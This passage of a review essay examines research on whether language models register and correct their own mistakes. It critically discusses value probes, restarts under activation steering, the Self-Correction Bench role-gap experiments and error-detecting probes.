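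To find TD errors, Xu and colleagues divided each response into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from every paragraph break. They estimated the value at each break as the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reached the right answer. They then trained a second probe on the changes in value, keeping only paragraphs where the value had changed by more than 0.3.

The probe's output agreed only loosely with the TD errors. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, averaged 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model and was lower at the other thresholds tested. The researchers also tracked one coordinate in layer 5 through individual solutions. In the four cases shown, it peaked when a model that seemed likely to fail found an important step, and dipped when one that seemed likely to succeed made a mistake.

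### A change in value or the value itself

Xu and colleagues calculated the TD errors outside the network, by finishing each solution many times and marking the results, and then trained the probe to reproduce them. The network did not receive these rollouts as input. The probe therefore shows that the activations contain information related to the change in value, but not that the network subtracts an earlier estimate from a later one.

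The probe may detect only how well the solution is going now. After a rise of more than 0.3, the value must be above 0.3, and after a fall of more than 0.3, it must be below 0.7. A signal for the current value would therefore separate many rises from falls without recording the earlier expectation. A better test would compare solutions that rose to a value with solutions that fell to the same value, such as 0.5 after 0.1 and 0.5 after 0.9. A TD signal would be positive in the first case and negative in the second. Xu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

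The practical test of the dopamine probe has the same limitation. Each model wrote four candidates for each next step, and the probe selected one. Averaged over three models, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.3 per cent with the probe and 66.1 per cent with random choices. But all four candidates follow the same partial solution, so they share an earlier value, and ranking them by TD error gives the same order as ranking them by current value.

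Before training the dopamine probe, Xu and colleagues rescaled each activation coordinate using its average and spread over the whole response. The rescaled activation at an early paragraph therefore depends partly on text the network had not yet generated.

The experiment that comes closest to showing that the network uses this information sets value neurons to zero. Zeroing the top 1 per cent in one layer cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had little effect. On factual questions, tested in only one layer, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set and fell by 3.0 on another.

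The model's reasoning clearly depends on these coordinates, but perhaps not because they estimate success. They could carry something else that matters in long calculations, where small disturbances also have more time to build up. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but don't give its results.

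In a further test, zeroing the 20 per cent of coordinates in earlier layers that were most important to the value probe moved the peaks and troughs of the layer-5 coordinate. Zeroing a random 20 per cent changed them little. This is consistent with the coordinate depending on estimates of value. But removing 1 per cent can severely damage the model's ability to do mathematics, so removing 20 per cent probably disturbs much else.

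Value information was present in layers 2 to 4, so the architecture would allow a later position to read an earlier value estimate and compare it with its own in a higher layer. To test whether the model uses the result, an experimenter could lower the dopamine neurons' activations during a sound solution and see whether the model went back to check its work. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of steering to future research.

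### Restarts under steering

The model visibly interrupts itself in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. They took the topics from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, called latents.

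In one example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked how to calculate probability while a latent for body positions was strengthened. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The steering was still active, and the second attempt included an odd reference to Snell's law, from optics.

The code sampled every token in this reply from the steered network's distribution, so the text is self-generated and on-policy for that network. But the unsteered network would have given many of these tokens very low probabilities, so the text is off-policy for it.

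The steering entered at layer 33 of 80, so the layers below it computed exactly what an unsteered model would have computed on the same text. A partial prediction or plan in those layers could therefore conflict with the tokens that the steering produced. Such conflicts would be much less common in ordinary sampling.

Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in fewer than 1 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, not responses that returned to the question without one. They found no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering, but those responses averaged about 91 out of 100, so there was little to correct.

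The visible text is clearly enough to cause a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered responses and prefilled them in an unsteered copy of Llama. This copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95 per cent of its corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The steered model's restart rate excludes prompts on which it had corrected itself early, so the gap in restart rates may be overstated.

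As with prefilled responses, the model may detect that the text doesn't fit the question without comparing it with an earlier prediction. The experiment also can't show whether the text's origin matters, because the supplied and self-generated cases also differ in whether steering is active.

Steering seemed to make the restart itself useful. McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the steered model stayed on topic after its own correction and after an on-topic opening of the same length. The continuation scored 54.5 after the correction, 30.4 after the other opening, and 8.7 with no opening. The wording of the correction may have helped, or the act of correcting may have engaged other parts of the network.

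### Features that contribute to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for latents involved in restarting. They paired each question with its own answer, then with an answer to a different question, and found 26 latents that responded differently to the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with multiple attempts by about a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Successful restarts fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random latents with similar activity produced no reduction, so the effect seems specific to those 26.

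The result is less clear on 20 new prompts. McKenzie and colleagues report that removing latents cut successful restarts by 30 to 45 per cent. But when they removed all 26, the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent of about 240 responses, or roughly three responses. Removing only some of them had a larger effect, but with so few cases that could easily be chance.

The latents would best fit an error comparison if they were active only when the answer departed from the question. About half were more active in off-topic text, but many of the others showed no clear difference or the opposite pattern. Removing either group reduced restarts, but three-quarters of the multiple attempts remained after the removal of all 26 latents. These latents contribute to restarts, but they may do so by helping to produce phrases of hesitation or correction instead of measuring a mismatch.

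A model can also learn to restart its answers more often without getting better at correcting them, so a "Wait" in its output is weak evidence that it has noticed an error. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on made-up examples in which an assistant goes off topic, apologises and gives a proper answer. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

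### The same mistake in two roles

Most mistakes in ordinary use don't come from steering, and models often leave them uncorrected. One explanation is that models lack the knowledge to correct them. Tsui (2025) tried to rule this out in *Self-Correction Bench* by presenting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the assistant's turn begins "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. A model that corrects only the user's version evidently has the knowledge.

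Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. The questions ranged from simple sums to difficult mathematics. For each model, Tsui measured the share of cases in which it reached the right answer, and calculated the gap as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the assistant's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

The average gap was 64.5 per cent. The gap is the relative drop in accuracy when the mistake is in the model's own turn instead of the user's message, not the share of mistakes left uncorrected. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 65.2 per cent of school mathematics problems when the mistake was in the user's message and 1.9 per cent when it was in the model's own turn, a gap of 97 per cent.

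Adding "Wait" after the mistake in the assistant's turn reduced the average gap by 89.3 per cent. On the school problems, average accuracy across the models rose from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent they reached when the mistake was in the user's message. The models could correct most of these mistakes once something prompted them to do so.

Part of the gap may arise because the assistant's turn looks complete after "The answer is 3.", so the model can end it there. When the same sentence is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and it might solve the problem afresh without checking that answer. Adding "Wait" keeps the model from ending its turn at that point and makes a correction a natural continuation. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the turn's position.

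### A direction for conversational role

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui averaged the residual stream at the last token of each mistake, once with the mistakes in the user's message and once with them in the assistant's turn. Subtracting the user average from the assistant average gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction.

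When Tsui moved the activations along this direction towards the user's role, the models corrected more mistakes in the assistant's turn. On the school problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9 per cent to 25.8 per cent at a moderate strength and 31.4 per cent at a higher one, still well below the 65.2 per cent for mistakes in the user's message. Moving the activations by the same amount in a random direction left accuracy at about 2 or 3 per cent. A direction that Tsui computed on one set of problems also worked on others. The text stayed the same, so whether the model corrects a mistake depends partly on how it represents the speaker.

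"Wait" seems to work differently, since it hardly moved the activations along the role direction. The model may have learned that people usually reconsider something after "Wait", whoever is speaking.

Training can explain why assistants seldom recheck their output unprompted. In most of the ordinary post-training datasets that Tsui examined, at least half of the responses contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of text from reasoning models, the median response contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its gap by 76.0 per cent. Reasoning models had little or no gap, so the average gap of 64.5 per cent is probably a poor guide to newer models with this kind of training.

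### Inserted and natural mistakes

Tsui inserted the mistake in both versions of the test, so the 64.5 per cent gap measures the effect of conversational role, not of whether the model sampled the tokens itself. If a model did sample "The answer is 3.", it would continue as it does after the inserted sentence, because the same tokens produce the same activations. But it would hardly ever sample that sentence, whereas the mistakes a model makes on its own usually had a fair probability.

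This makes the inserted mistakes a useful test of surprise. A model that can add 1 and 1 should assign "3" a very low probability, and Asvin G. and Lindsey's results suggest that an unlikely token affects later predictions regardless of who wrote it. Yet many models ended the turn after the mistake, so surprise can apparently make a network less certain without making it correct the mistake.

Tsui tested natural mistakes separately, using wrong answers that three models had given and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as part of the user's message, the models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question. The samples were small, since the lowest figure represents about 6 of 138 mistakes and the highest about 14 of 130.

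Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many of the uncorrected mistakes the models had the knowledge to catch. The true number could be even lower, since a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds by luck. In the other 90 per cent or so of cases, the model may not have known the answer, or it may have known it and still accepted the user's version. The test also can't measure how often models notice their own mistakes in general, because it left out every mistake that a model had already corrected.

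### Missing corrections and missing comparisons

A model that doesn't correct a mistake may still have registered a mismatch. Correcting the mistake also requires locating it, finding a better answer and interrupting a reply that may already look finished. The effect of "Wait" suggests that interrupting the reply is often the obstacle.

Some networks carry information about mistakes that they don't correct. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) used Sudoku puzzles to test models that fill in many positions of a text in parallel. Probes could detect wrong digits from the models' activations. But when the researchers erased a wrong digit and let the model predict it again, the old digit usually remained more likely than the right one. These models work differently from ordinary transformers, but it seems possible that ordinary transformers also carry information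 about mistakes they don't correct.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar finding in ordinary language models. Researchers took activations from chains of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer and copied them into runs where the model had to answer directly. Some of these activations led it to the right answer, so the failed reasoning still contained the information needed to solve the problem.

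However, a probe that detects a mistake doesn't necessarily show that the network compared the text with its own prediction. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model had stated it, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. But the activations did not outperform every method that used only the visible text, such as a language model trained to judge it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations improved error detection by only 0.002 to 0.06 on the same scale once the detector had information from the output. A probe may therefore find signs of a mistake that any careful reader could find.

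Successful corrections are also ambiguous, because a model can correct "1 + 1 = 3" without comparing it with its earlier prediction. The best test would use the model's own rare slips. If a model answers "Paris" 99 times in 100, researchers could collect the few replies in which it samples "Lyon". Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a failure to correct those replies. Researchers could then measure the surprise signal at "Lyon" and see whether strengthening it makes a correction more likely. If the signal was strong even when no correction followed, the network would have detected something unusual without correcting it. To show that the signal came from comparing "Lyon" with a stored prediction, researchers would still need to change that prediction while keeping "Lyon" in place.
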